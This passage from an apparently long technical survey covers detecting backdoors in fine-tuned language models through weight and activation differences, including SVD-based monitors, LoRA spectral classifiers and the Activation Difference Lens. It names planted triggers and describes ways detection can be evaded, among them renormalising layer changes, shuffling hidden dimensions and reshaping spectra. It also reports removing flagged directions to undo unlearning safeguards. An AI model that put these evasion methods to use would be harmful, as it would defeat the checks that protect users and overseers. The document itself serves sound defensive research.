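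The location of the zeros is therefore more informative than their number. Rounding scatters unchanged entries through every matrix, whereas a ROME-style edit leaves whole matrices unchanged. LoRA does too, because its users choose which kinds of matrix to train, but they normally train the same kinds in many layers. A change to a single matrix in one layer is hard to explain as ordinary fine-tuning, though it could still be a harmless correction of one fact.

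The positions of the changed entries depend partly on the base model. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of entries that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In one middle layer, this overlap averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix. It would have been 0.37 to 0.47 if each run had changed the same number of entries at random positions. (If two runs each change a random 60 per cent of entries, 36 per cent change in both and 84 per cent change in at least one, so the overlap is 0.43.) The changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns. When the researchers rotated the base model's weights without altering its function, the overlap beyond chance disappeared. Two suspect models may therefore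 have changed in the same places only because they share a base model.

### What a normal profile looks like

Fine-tuning changes some layers more than others even when it adds no hidden trigger. Zhao and colleagues compared base and supervised versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the attention weights changed most in the top layers. A tester who looked only for the layer with the largest change would often pick one near the top, even in a clean model.

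The training method also affects how much each layer changes. *NormTune* (2026) reports that LoRA and two similar methods changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in the earlier layers. On tasks that needed less reasoning, the early layers did not lag significantly. A small change in the early layers could therefore reflect the training method or the task. To judge a suspect checkpoint, the tester needs clean fine-tunes of the same reference model, preferably made with a similar training method.

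Khilar measured how much such fine-tunes vary, using small models that all learned the same capital-city task. For each clean model, Khilar took the norm of the weight change at each place (the attention readers or the MLP readers of one layer) and divided it by the median norm at that place across all the clean models.

| Model | Clean range, as a multiple of the median | 0.8 × the lowest value |
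|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.960–1.047 | 0.768 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.852–1.199 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.595–1.274 | 0.476 |

A change 10 per cent larger than the median would stand out on SmolLM2. On Qwen, a clean model's change can be 27 per cent above the median or 40 per cent below it, so a tester who applied SmolLM2's limits to Qwen would flag clean models.

A small sample of clean models gives a poor estimate of the normal range of weight changes. Suppose a tester has five clean fine-tunes and compares them with a sixth, trained in the same way. At any given matrix, the sixth model's change is equally likely to hold each rank from smallest to largest, so it has a two in six chance of falling outside the range of the other five. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 168 attention and MLP matrices, so on average 56 of them would be out of range in a clean model. These 56 would not be independent warnings.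 *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* notes that matrices in the same layer are related, and therefore resamples whole layers when it estimates uncertainty.

Khilar at first used the clean range to decide which layers to examine, skipping any place where the change was less than 0.8 times the lowest clean value. Each additional clean model could only lower that minimum, so more data made the rule looser. The rule also skipped every place in a model trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, whether or not the model had a backdoor. It was also easy to evade. When GPT-2 models had backdoors only in their later layers, training the early layers further on clean data raised the change there to as much as 0.954 of the clean median, and the backdoors still worked. Khilar eventually abandoned norm thresholds and kept only a check for changes of exactly zero.

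A low learning rate also caused false alarms in Khilar's backdoor detector, which scores how strongly the weight change acts on each token. The detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate, with scores only 5 and 6 per cent above the threshold. A likely reason is that the detector compares the suspect model with a clean fine-tune rather than with the untouched base. If the suspect's own weight change is very small, subtracting the clean fine-tune leaves mostly the clean fine-tune's change with its sign reversed, which does not resemble the usual difference between two clean models.

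The remedy was to rescale the suspect's ΔW at each place so that its norm equaled the median clean norm. If a change has a norm of 0.005 and the clean median is 0.02, every entry is multiplied by four. After rescaling, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that run. Discarding the overall size of the change did not hurt detection, which suggests that the size had mainly reflected the recipe. The models had at most half a billion parameters, and the threshold for Qwen was based on a single clean model.

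Telling unusual from malicious is also difficult in larger models. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested a scanner on 22 model files, five of them backdoored. The scanner combines several kinds of evidence, can work without a reference, and labels each file "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It labelled four of the backdoored files "backdoored", but labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean files. A tester would have had no indication of which of those 18 files was backdoored.

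The four correct verdicts depended on generated text as well as weights. The scanner gives its strongest label only to files whose generated text contains something dangerous, such as a request to launch a program, because harmless adaptation can also produce unusual weights. Tanveer refined the rule on some of the same files, so four out of five is not an estimate of how often it would catch a new backdoor.

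### Does the changed place cause the behaviour?

Suppose the tester has found a layer that changed far more than it does in clean fine-tunes. To find out whether the backdoor depends on that layer, a researcher can restore its weights to their reference values, leave the rest of the suspect alone, and run the result. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) gives a general formula for such hybrids, which it calls grafting:

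θ(γ) = γ ⊙ θ_S + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_R

Here θ_S and θ_R are all the weights of the suspect and the reference, γ is a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A one in γ keeps the suspect's weight, and a zero replaces it with the reference's.

If the backdoor disappears when γ is zero in one region, the changes in that region were necessary. If it survives when γ is one only in that region, those changes were sufficient. The two tests can disagree. For example, if layers 3 and 5 had each learned to detect the trigger, and either was enough, restoring just one of them would have no effect. A researcher who tested one layer at a time would conclude that neither mattered, yet grafting either layer's changes onto the reference would reproduce the backdoor. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) refines the test by switching components between the two models at individual token positions,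 to find a subset that reproduces the fine-tuned output.

Researchers can use this test on a backdoor only if they can set the backdoor off. It suits experiments with planted triggers, but a tester who does not yet know the trigger cannot measure the backdoor's success rate while restoring layers.

Khilar knew the triggers and could therefore test whether restoring the changed weights removed the backdoor. The token scores came from the reader matrices of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and they usually pointed to the right trigger. But after Khilar restored all of those matrices to their reference values, the backdoor still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. This may be because the writer matrices and the odd-numbered layers were still changed. Restoring any four consecutive layers did not remove the backdoor either. In three different models, the backdoor stopped working only after Khilar restored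 the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. The backdoor needed the early-layer changes as a group, but they seem to have been redundant with one another.

Further training on clean data in the early layers of one Qwen model removed its backdoor, but a token from the trigger phrase still ranked first in the scores. A trace in the weights therefore does not prove that the trace causes a behaviour or that the behaviour still exists.

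The size of a change doesn't determine its effect either. Khilar took eight models with backdoors above layer 12 and filled layers 0 to 12 with changes of the size normally seen in clean fine-tuning. Four of the eight backdoors stopped working when these changes came from another clean fine-tune, but all eight kept working when the changes were random noise of the same size. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) found a similar difference in ordinary fine-tuning. Training randomly chosen parameters left the model's top 25 predicted tokens almost unchanged, while training carefully selected ones had a clear effect for a similar amount of weight change. Most of the selected parameters were in the lower layers, but the predictions diverged most in the later layers, so an effect can appear far from the weights that cause it.

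Hase and colleagues had already distinguished finding where a model holds a fact from finding where to change it, though people often treat these as the same task. They located facts in GPT-J by causal tracing. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for the landmark's name reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original internal vectors back into a few layers at a time. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

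They then used ROME to write a false answer into different layers, for 652 facts. The edits generally worked no better in layers where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Results were similar for variants of the task, including erasing a fact. The researchers hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

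The tester's situation is slightly different, because causal tracing is used to look for a fact in the activations of one model, while ΔW shows exactly which weights differ between two. But the hypothesis fits Khilar's redundant layers well, and it implies that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a behaviour is located.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested that implication. Earlier work had picked out 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as governing truthfulness, and a simple edit worked much better there than at random heads. Wang and Veitch instead searched for the best edit at each set of heads. The random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched fine-tuning that was not restricted to particular heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen single heads were just as effective on their own.

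Khilar found a similar case in six models. An edit that removed the early layers' response to the recovered trigger token cut the backdoor's average success from 100 to 10 per cent, even though restoring weights in those layers had had almost no effect. Deleting the token from the prompt cut success to 5 per cent, although the backdoor is not in the prompt, so a drop in success does not by itself show where the backdoor is.

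Later work suggests that location can matter when it is known accurately. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) finds that targeting located components works better than choosing components at random for factual knowledge, which is mostly in the MLPs, but that this does not hold in general. It also finds that further training can change which components are responsible for a task. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted invented people's details in known weights of two OLMo models, then tried to erase them with three existing methods. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a weight from the right place above one from elsewhere, so guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515.

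A fourth method, which was given the true locations, scored 0.915. It also left the fewest email addresses recoverable after retraining, but had no advantage for phone and licence numbers. If an edit changed only one matrix, a tester with a trusted reference has similar information, because ΔW is zero everywhere else. After a full fine-tune, nearly every weight has changed, and the sizes of the changes alone do not show which weights the backdoor depends on.

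## What do the main directions of a weight change show?

The norm of ΔW measures how much a matrix changed, but not what the change does to an input. A tester can learn more by splitting ΔW into simple parts, each of which responds to one pattern in the matrix's input and adds one fixed vector to its output. If a backdoor accounts for some of the strongest parts, the tester can examine a few dozen directions per layer instead of millions of weights.

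### Splitting a matrix into directions

The usual tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which exists for every matrix:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are the right singular vectors. They have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the left singular vectors u₁, u₂ and so on. The singular values σ are never negative, and the largest comes first. When the matrix receives an input a, the weight change adds

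ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

to its output. So v₁ is the input pattern that the change amplifies most, u₁ is what the change writes when that pattern is present, and σ₁ is how strongly it does so.

Suppose ΔW has rows (3, 4) and (0.8, −0.6). Its singular values are 5 and 1. The first pair of singular vectors is v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₁ = (1, 0), and the second is v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and u₂ = (0, 1). The change adds (5, 0) to the output when the input is v₁, but only (0, 1) when the input is v₂. The input (1, 0) is a little closer to v₂ than to v₁, with dot products of 0.8 and 0.6, but the change adds (3, 0.8), mostly along u₁, because the first direction is five times as strong. The squared norm of ΔW is the sum of the squared singular values, 25 + 1 = 26, so the first direction accounts for 96 per cent of it.

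For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, the right singular vectors of the weight change are directions in that stream and the natural place to look for traces of a trigger. For a matrix that writes to the stream, the left singular vectors are a better guide to the hidden behaviour. Testers can try to translate either kind of vector into tokens.

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both u₁ and v₁ leaves their product unchanged. A tester therefore has to take a strong negative match with a direction as seriously as a strong positive one. Singular vectors also have to be perpendicular, but the directions learned in training can overlap. If a model learned two behaviours along overlapping directions during fine-tuning, each of the top singular vectors could be a mixture of both.

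### How many directions a fine-tune uses

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. LoRA limits the rank of a weight update by writing it as ΔW = BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. A reduces any input to r numbers, and B can only use those numbers as coefficients to combine its r columns. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, at most 16 of the 4,096 singular values of ΔW can be nonzero.

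Full fine-tuning has no such limit, and its changes are irregular enough that ΔW usually has as many nonzero singular values as rows. The useful measure is how much of the change the first few directions account for.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives a simplified argument for expecting a few main directions to account for much of a weight change. When a model trains on one example, the gradient for a matrix is g·vᵀ, where g is an error vector and v is the matrix's input. If training repeats the same input, every step subtracts a multiple of some g·vᵀ, so the total change is a weighted sum of the error vectors times vᵀ. This has rank one, and its right singular vector points along v. Poisoned examples that all contain the same trigger should produce similar inputs at the trigger's position, so their updates should concentrate in a few directions. The argument is only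 suggestive, because real inputs vary and the inputs to later layers shift while the earlier layers train. The paper also cites Jain and colleagues, who found that safety fine-tuning changed activations most along the top singular vectors of ΔW.

A weight change can be concentrated in a few directions and still be small compared with the weights it modifies. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen) finds that the singular values of LoRA updates are far smaller than those of the pretrained weights. An SVD of the suspect model's weight matrix, without first subtracting the other checkpoint's, would therefore mostly reflect pretraining.

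### A small change under rounding noise

A change along one or several directions can stand out from rounding errors that are larger in total. For example, a backdoor might make a rank-8 change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a norm of 0.1 per cent of the weight norm, while rounding to bfloat16 adds errors with a norm of 0.15 per cent. If the eight singular values of the backdoor's change are equal, each is 0.1/√8, or about 0.035 per cent of the weight norm, because their squares add up to the squared norm of the change.

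In a matrix of this size, the strongest direction of independent rounding errors has about 2/√4,096, or 1/32, of the errors' total norm. The strength of that direction is 0.0047 per cent of the weight norm, and each direction of the backdoor is about 7.5 times as strong.

The singular values are unlikely to be equal, although assuming so is convenient. If the first direction had half of the squared norm and the other seven shared the rest equally, the first would be 15 times as strong as the noise and each of the others 5.7 times as strong.

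In practice, the other changes from fine-tuning obscure a backdoor more than rounding does. A model that learned a backdoor usually learned a task, a tone or a set of refusals in the same training run, and these also produce strong directions. Whether the backdoor ranks near the top has to be tested.

### A monitor built from the top directions

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this with a monitor called WeightWatch. In each layer, it subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect's for two matrices that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the MLP down matrix. It then takes the SVD of each difference and keeps the top 20 left singular vectors, which gives 40 directions per layer. It skips the last three layers for numerical reasons, so it watches 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model.

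The suspect model then runs on ordinary conversations. After each layer, the monitor computes the cosine between the residual stream at every token and each of that layer's directions, and records the lowest and highest values separately for the user's tokens and the model's. The backdoor experiments used about 50,000 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and UltraChat, and held back a tenth of them to measure false alarms.

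After this calibration, the monitor flags any input with a token whose cosine falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01. Suppose one direction is (0, 1) and ordinary text produced cosines between −0.05 and 0.12. A token with the residual vector (3, 1) has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the monitor flags it. The operator can reject the input, or let the model continue after removing the component along that direction, which leaves (3, 0).

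The monitor widens the range to include each input it flags, so a second use of the same trigger could go unflagged. The reported detection rates are for the first use.

The false alarm rate has an upper bound if new conversations resemble the old ones. Among n conversations, the newest is equally likely to have any rank on a given direction, so it sets a new minimum or maximum with probability 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For user tokens alone, with 1,160 directions and 45,000 calibration conversations, this bound is 5.2 per cent. The measured rates on the backdoored models were below 1 per cent, probably because the same unusual conversations set new extremes on many directions and because of the 0.01 margin.

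### What the monitor caught

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with planted backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, and models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" a topic. For the second group, the monitor had to flag questions about the unlearned topic.

| Suspect models | Prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
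| LoRA, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one string or a required pair | 100% | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, several alternative triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning, five models | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned biological and cyber hazards (Zephyr-RMU) | 34% | 36% | 0.74% |
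| Unlearned harmful content (Circuit Breaker) | 89% | 95% | 0.90% |

The paper's text gives a range of 93 to 100 per cent for the nine backdoor set-ups, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67 per cent. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that lower figure to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration conversations. But when they repeated the training with invented triggers such as "BADMAGIC", the monitor flagged only 53 per cent of prompts, rising to 70 per cent by the end of the answer. Common words can explain only part of the shortfall, although the retrained model was also somewhat incoherent.

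A single direction can isolate a trigger. In the fourth layer of one of the poisoned reinforcement-learning models, the twelfth-strongest direction of the attention output matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. A tester who examined only the strongest direction would have missed it. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in activations instead of weights, made the same separation when the data included 313 triggered prompts but failed when it included 10.

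Measuring only the size of the activation change was much less reliable. For another of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan set a threshold that about 2 per cent of ordinary prompts exceeded. It was exceeded by 11.5 per cent of harmful prompts with the trigger and 72 per cent of harmful prompts without the trigger. Safety training had changed the model's response to harmful requests more than poisoning had changed its response to the trigger. Separate directions could distinguish the two effects.

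Subtracting the reference weights also mattered. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the SVD to the suspect's weights without this subtraction, the monitor still flagged every triggered prompt on two of the five models, but on another it flagged 7 per cent of triggered prompts and nearly 10 per cent of ordinary conversations. They acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the method by shuffling the model's hidden dimensions, so a tester has to align the two checkpoints first.

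### How far the detection rates generalize

The fully fine-tuned models were a favourable test because the backdoor was a large part of what they learned in fine-tuning. Their training set had 1,252 examples of harmful and benign requests, half of which contained the trigger. An attacker who hid a few dozen poisoned examples in a large ordinary dataset might leave a weaker trace, perhaps outside the top 20 directions.

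The choice of training data made a large difference to detection rates. In an earlier version of the experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan trained on a public backdoor dataset, and the monitor flagged 82, 38 and 47 per cent of prompts for the three trigger types. They replaced the dataset because the models produced incoherent text, and the rates rose to 100, 100 and 93 per cent.

The monitor may also flag a trigger before the backdoor works. Zhong and Raghunathan saved five training checkpoints of each fully fine-tuned model and estimate that the backdoor took hold around step 250. For the single-string and paired triggers, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. Fine-tuning had apparently changed how the model handled the trigger by then, although the trigger did not yet reliably unlock harmful answers. Similarly, the control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues had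 learned to recognise a trigger that did nothing.

Intervening on a direction gives better evidence that it affects behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan removed components along the flagged directions and recovered 77 per cent of Zephyr-RMU's original performance on a test of hazardous biology and 39 per cent on the matching cyber test. On the Circuit Breaker model, they combined this with an opening line that agreed to help, and 82 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 9.6 per cent for the best of three other attacks. The intervention worked least well on the model that had unlearned Harry Potter, although the monitor flagged 91 per cent of the questions about him.

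WeightWatch only checks inputs it is given, which is its main limitation for a tester looking for an unknown trigger. It can flag "Quartz ledger:" when a user types the phrase, but it does not generate the phrase from the weights. It is therefore a defence for a running system, and would help a tester find a trigger only if the tester already had text containing the trigger or something close to it.

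### Reading released models through their extreme inputs

Zhong and Raghunathan also reversed the procedure to audit released models. They ran OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same million conversations and, for each direction, collected the ten conversations with the highest cosines and the ten with the lowest. They then had GPT-5.1 describe, in at most ten words, what these conversations had in common. The audit can find unusual behaviour only if it appears in the conversations, whereas the monitor works best if it is absent from them. They state that the audit cannot find a backdoor if no conversation contains its trigger.

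Some of the labels matched the models' actual behaviour. For Qwen, 26 directions had descriptions mentioning emojis, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. All three models had directions associated with prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

However, the number of directions is a poor measure of a behaviour's strength. OLMo used emojis about four times as often as Llama despite having fewer emoji directions. Because OLMo's training data is public, Zhong and Raghunathan could also compare the labels with samples from it. Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1 per cent of the examples but had three directions, while political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent and had none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training data can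 have little effect on a model's behaviour, and recommend testing the behaviour directly.

### Labelling an adapter without running it

Public sites host far more LoRA adapters than anyone could test by hand, so several researchers have trained classifiers to label them as backdoored or clean from ΔW alone. These classifiers mainly use the spectrum, the list of singular values, and ignore the singular vectors. The rationale is that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so it should concentrate the update in fewer directions than an ordinary task does.

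The spectrum of BA is quick to compute because BA has low rank. QR decompositions give B = Q_B·R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A·R_A, where the Q matrices have perpendicular columns of length one and the R matrices are r × r. The nonzero singular values of BA are those of R_B·R_Aᵀ. For a rank-16 adapter, this means computing the singular values of a 16 × 16 matrix instead of one with millions of entries.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five numbers for each of the four attention matrices in layer 21. They are the largest singular value, the norm, the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values, the entropy of all the singular values' shares, and the kurtosis of ΔW's entries, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. In the example with singular values 5 and 1, the shares are 5/6 and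 1/6, so the entropy is −(5/6)·ln(5/6) − (1/6)·ln(1/6), or 0.45, compared with 0.69 if both values were equal. A logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter is backdoored.

An earlier version of this work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97 per cent accuracy with fewer than 2 per cent false positives on 500 adapters (400 of them clean) for one Llama model. The later version covers models from three families, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each family, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind, all of which it labelled correctly.

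That result doesn't show that the classifier can recognise a new attack, because the backdoors in the test used the same two triggers as those in the training set, "cf" and "Important update:". Zero errors on 50 clean adapters is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6 per cent. Even at 2 per cent, if a large site scanned 100,000 adapters and 100 were backdoored, the classifier would flag 1,998 clean adapters along with, at most, the 100 backdoored ones.

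The most informative of the five statistics also varied between models. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Kurtosis alone reached an average AUC of 0.98 on Llama but 0.79 on Gemma, where entropy did better. The norm was the weakest of the five on all three model families, at 0.57 to 0.61, which fits the earlier evidence that the size of a change mostly reflects how the model was trained.

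The top direction of the weight change showed little sign of the backdoor when few training examples were poisoned. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the top direction of Llama's attention output update into tokens and looked for the backdoor's output word, a form of "HACKED". The word was usually missing from the top 20 tokens when 1 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, but its average rank was about 5 when 5 per cent were poisoned.

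### Attacks and adapters the classifier has not seen

A tester rarely knows which attack to expect, so in *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on some kinds of backdoor and tested it on others. Z-PEFT calculates spectral statistics separately for each attention head in the query and value updates of every layer. With 16 statistics for each of 32 heads, it reduces a matrix of 16.8 million entries to 512 numbers. Like the other classifier, it uses logistic regression. The adapters came from PADBench, a public library of 13,300 adapters, and most experiments used those for Llama-2-7B.

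Z-PEFT had an AUC of 0.999 on new adapters from settings included in its training. Pitzalis and colleagues then trained it on a wide mix of attacks, withholding one at a time. The AUC was between 0.878 and 0.998 for four withheld attacks on a news-classification task, with triggers ranging from an inserted sentence to a particular writing style. It was only 0.635 for a withheld attack on the instruction-following dataset Alpaca, even though the training set included another backdoor from the same collection.

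Z-PEFT worked well for unfamiliar LoRA ranks, with an AUC of at least 0.96, but not for every unfamiliar training method. When Pitzalis and colleagues withheld all adapters made with AdaLoRA, which assigns different ranks to different matrices during training, the AUC fell to 0.263. An AUC below 0.5 means that clean adapters tended to be scored as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Reversing the scores would have given an AUC of 0.737, but a tester would not have known to reverse them.

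Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the earlier classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on the four news attacks. Its average AUC on unseen attacks was 0.48 after training on one attack and 0.47 after training on three. It scored only 0.41, 0.45 and 0.64 on three of the attacks even after training on those same attacks, so novelty was probably not the main problem. This version used five numbers from a single layer, and PADBench contains only query and value updates, so this was not a direct test of the newer version, which uses 20 numbers.

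The accuracy figures for Z-PEFT need similar caution because Pitzalis and colleagues set the cut-off using the true number of backdoored adapters in each test set, which a real tester would not know. Neither group tested an attacker who trains an adapter to have a normal spectrum. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could spread the update over more matrices or directions, though this might weaken the backdoor.

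### Does detection get worse in larger models?

How well a weight-based detector works may depend on the size of the model. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reports that one such detector had an AUC of 1.00 on adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 0.65 on adapters for the 7-billion-parameter version. The adapters classified prompts as either attacks or harmless, and the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made them label an attack as harmless.

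The detector calculated the norm of the update to each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and measured how much these norms varied across the model. It did not use singular values, so the drop is evidence about the size and location of the changes, and only indirectly about their main directions.

The larger model's sample was also small, with 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters. An AUC of 0.65 means about 49 of the 76 pairs of one clean and one backdoored adapter were in the right order, and the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.14. The true value could be close to guessing or above 0.9. Lelle found that the random seed used for training affected the norms more than the number of poisoned examples did, so four clean adapters gave a poor estimate of the normal range.

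In a comment on the Hugging Face page for *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the author reports that the AUC returned to 1.00 in a larger model with 14 billion parameters and calls the drop "a 7B-class artifact, not a scaling law". Z-PEFT, which does use singular values, had an AUC of 1.00 on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 0.998 on a Llama model with 13 billion, but those tests used the same kind of backdoor it had been trained on.

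Differences between model families and training settings caused at least as much trouble as size. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, Lelle got an AUC of only 0.56 from the variation in norms but 1.00 from the average norm. That comparison used just six adapters, and a tester would not have known in advance which statistic to trust. The right threshold also depended on the LoRA rank. When Lelle applied the threshold for rank 16 to other Qwen adapters, it missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The adapter's configuration file lists the rank, so a tester can correct for it by training clean adapters of the same rank on the same base model.

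## What do activations and outputs on ordinary text reveal?

A monitor such as WeightWatch can flag a trigger only after somebody has typed it. Two other methods run the suspect and reference models on ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and look for a small shift that the fine-tuning causes on every input. The Activation Difference Lens measures this shift in the residual stream, and Diff Mining in the output scores. Both have identified what a model was fine-tuned on, but mostly in models whose new behaviour needs no trigger.

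### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on the same 10,000 texts. At the output of the middle layer, they subtract the reference's residual vector from the suspect's at each of the first five token positions, then average over the texts:

δ̄_j = (1/N) · Σ_n [h_S,j(x_n) − h_R,j(x_n)]

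Here x_n is the nth text, N is 10,000, j is the position, and h_S and h_R are the residual vectors of the suspect and the reference. The average keeps what the differences have in common. If three texts give differences of (0.2, 0.9), (−0.3, 1.1) and (0.1, 1.0), the first coordinates cancel and the mean is (0, 1), which the earlier toy output matrix maps to "whale".

Minder and colleagues read the five averages in three ways. The first is the logit lens.

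The second, Patchscope, passes the vector through the remaining layers, which the logit lens skips. The prompt repeats words in a pattern, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. At the middle layer, the tester replaces the question mark's vector with a multiple of δ̄_j. The model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the inserted vector represents. Because the example words can influence the answer, Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three.

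The size of the inserted vector also matters. They scale δ̄_j to the length of a typical activation, multiply it by 30 factors between 0.5 and 200, and use a language model to pick the factor that gives the most coherent list of tokens. The choices of three language models correlated only moderately, between 0.46 and 0.65.

The third way is steering, in which the tester adds a multiple of δ̄_j to the residual stream at every position while the suspect answers an unrelated request. The multiple is about the largest that still gives coherent text. When a model trained on risky financial advice was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your returns.

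### What an agent could work out

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave more widely. One had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning. The other six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word but never said it.

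A language model with access to the right answer judged between 20 and 80 per cent of Patchscope's top 20 tokens relevant to the fine-tune at the best of the five positions. Using either model's average activations without subtraction gave far fewer relevant tokens. Three graders differed in how many tokens they accepted, but the gap appeared with all three.

To test whether the readouts were useful, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. It then described the fine-tune, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A second kind of agent saw only ordinary answers and could send more prompts.

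| Agent | Prompts allowed | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation readouts | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation readouts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 required little detail. For the cake model, the agent only had to identify the subject as cake baking, and it had to name specific false facts to score higher. According to the paper's abstract, the readouts made agents "over 30 times better" at identifying details, but this depends on the 1 per cent in the last row. One model out of 33 would be 3 per cent, so that figure cannot be a simple count of models. The comparison at grade 2 is more reliable. The agents without readouts did very well on the secret-word models, whose replies explicitly mention that they are playing a guessing game.

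For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues used an imperfect reference, subtracting the plain pretrained model instead of the chat model that the fine-tune started from. The difference therefore also included all of the chat training. This weakened the trace of the false facts, but the agent's grades did not fall significantly.

### Why unrelated text carries a trace

All the documents in a narrow training set share a subject. If they are all about cakes, the model can lower its training loss by giving baking words a higher probability in every context, because the set contains no texts on other subjects, such as football, where doing so would raise the loss. Minder and colleagues therefore regard the trace as a form of overfitting. This may also explain why the trace is usually clearest in the first few tokens, where there is little context to indicate the subject.

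They tested the explanation by removing the shift from the suspect while it processed text. Let P be the projection onto the direction of δ̄, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along it. At every position, they replaced the suspect's activation with

h̃ = P·h_R + (I − P)·h_S

If δ̄ points along the first axis, the suspect's vector is (3, 2), and the reference's is (1, 1), then the result is (1, 2). It takes the first coordinate from the reference and keeps the suspect's second coordinate.

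If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the suspect worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text. The first effect appeared in all three models tested, and the second in the Qwen and Llama models. On Gemma, removing the shift slightly worsened predictions of ordinary text too, but so did replacing activations along comparison directions, made by subtracting pairs of the reference's activations. Fine-tuning had apparently changed Gemma's activations so much that putting back any part of the reference's activations disrupted the model.

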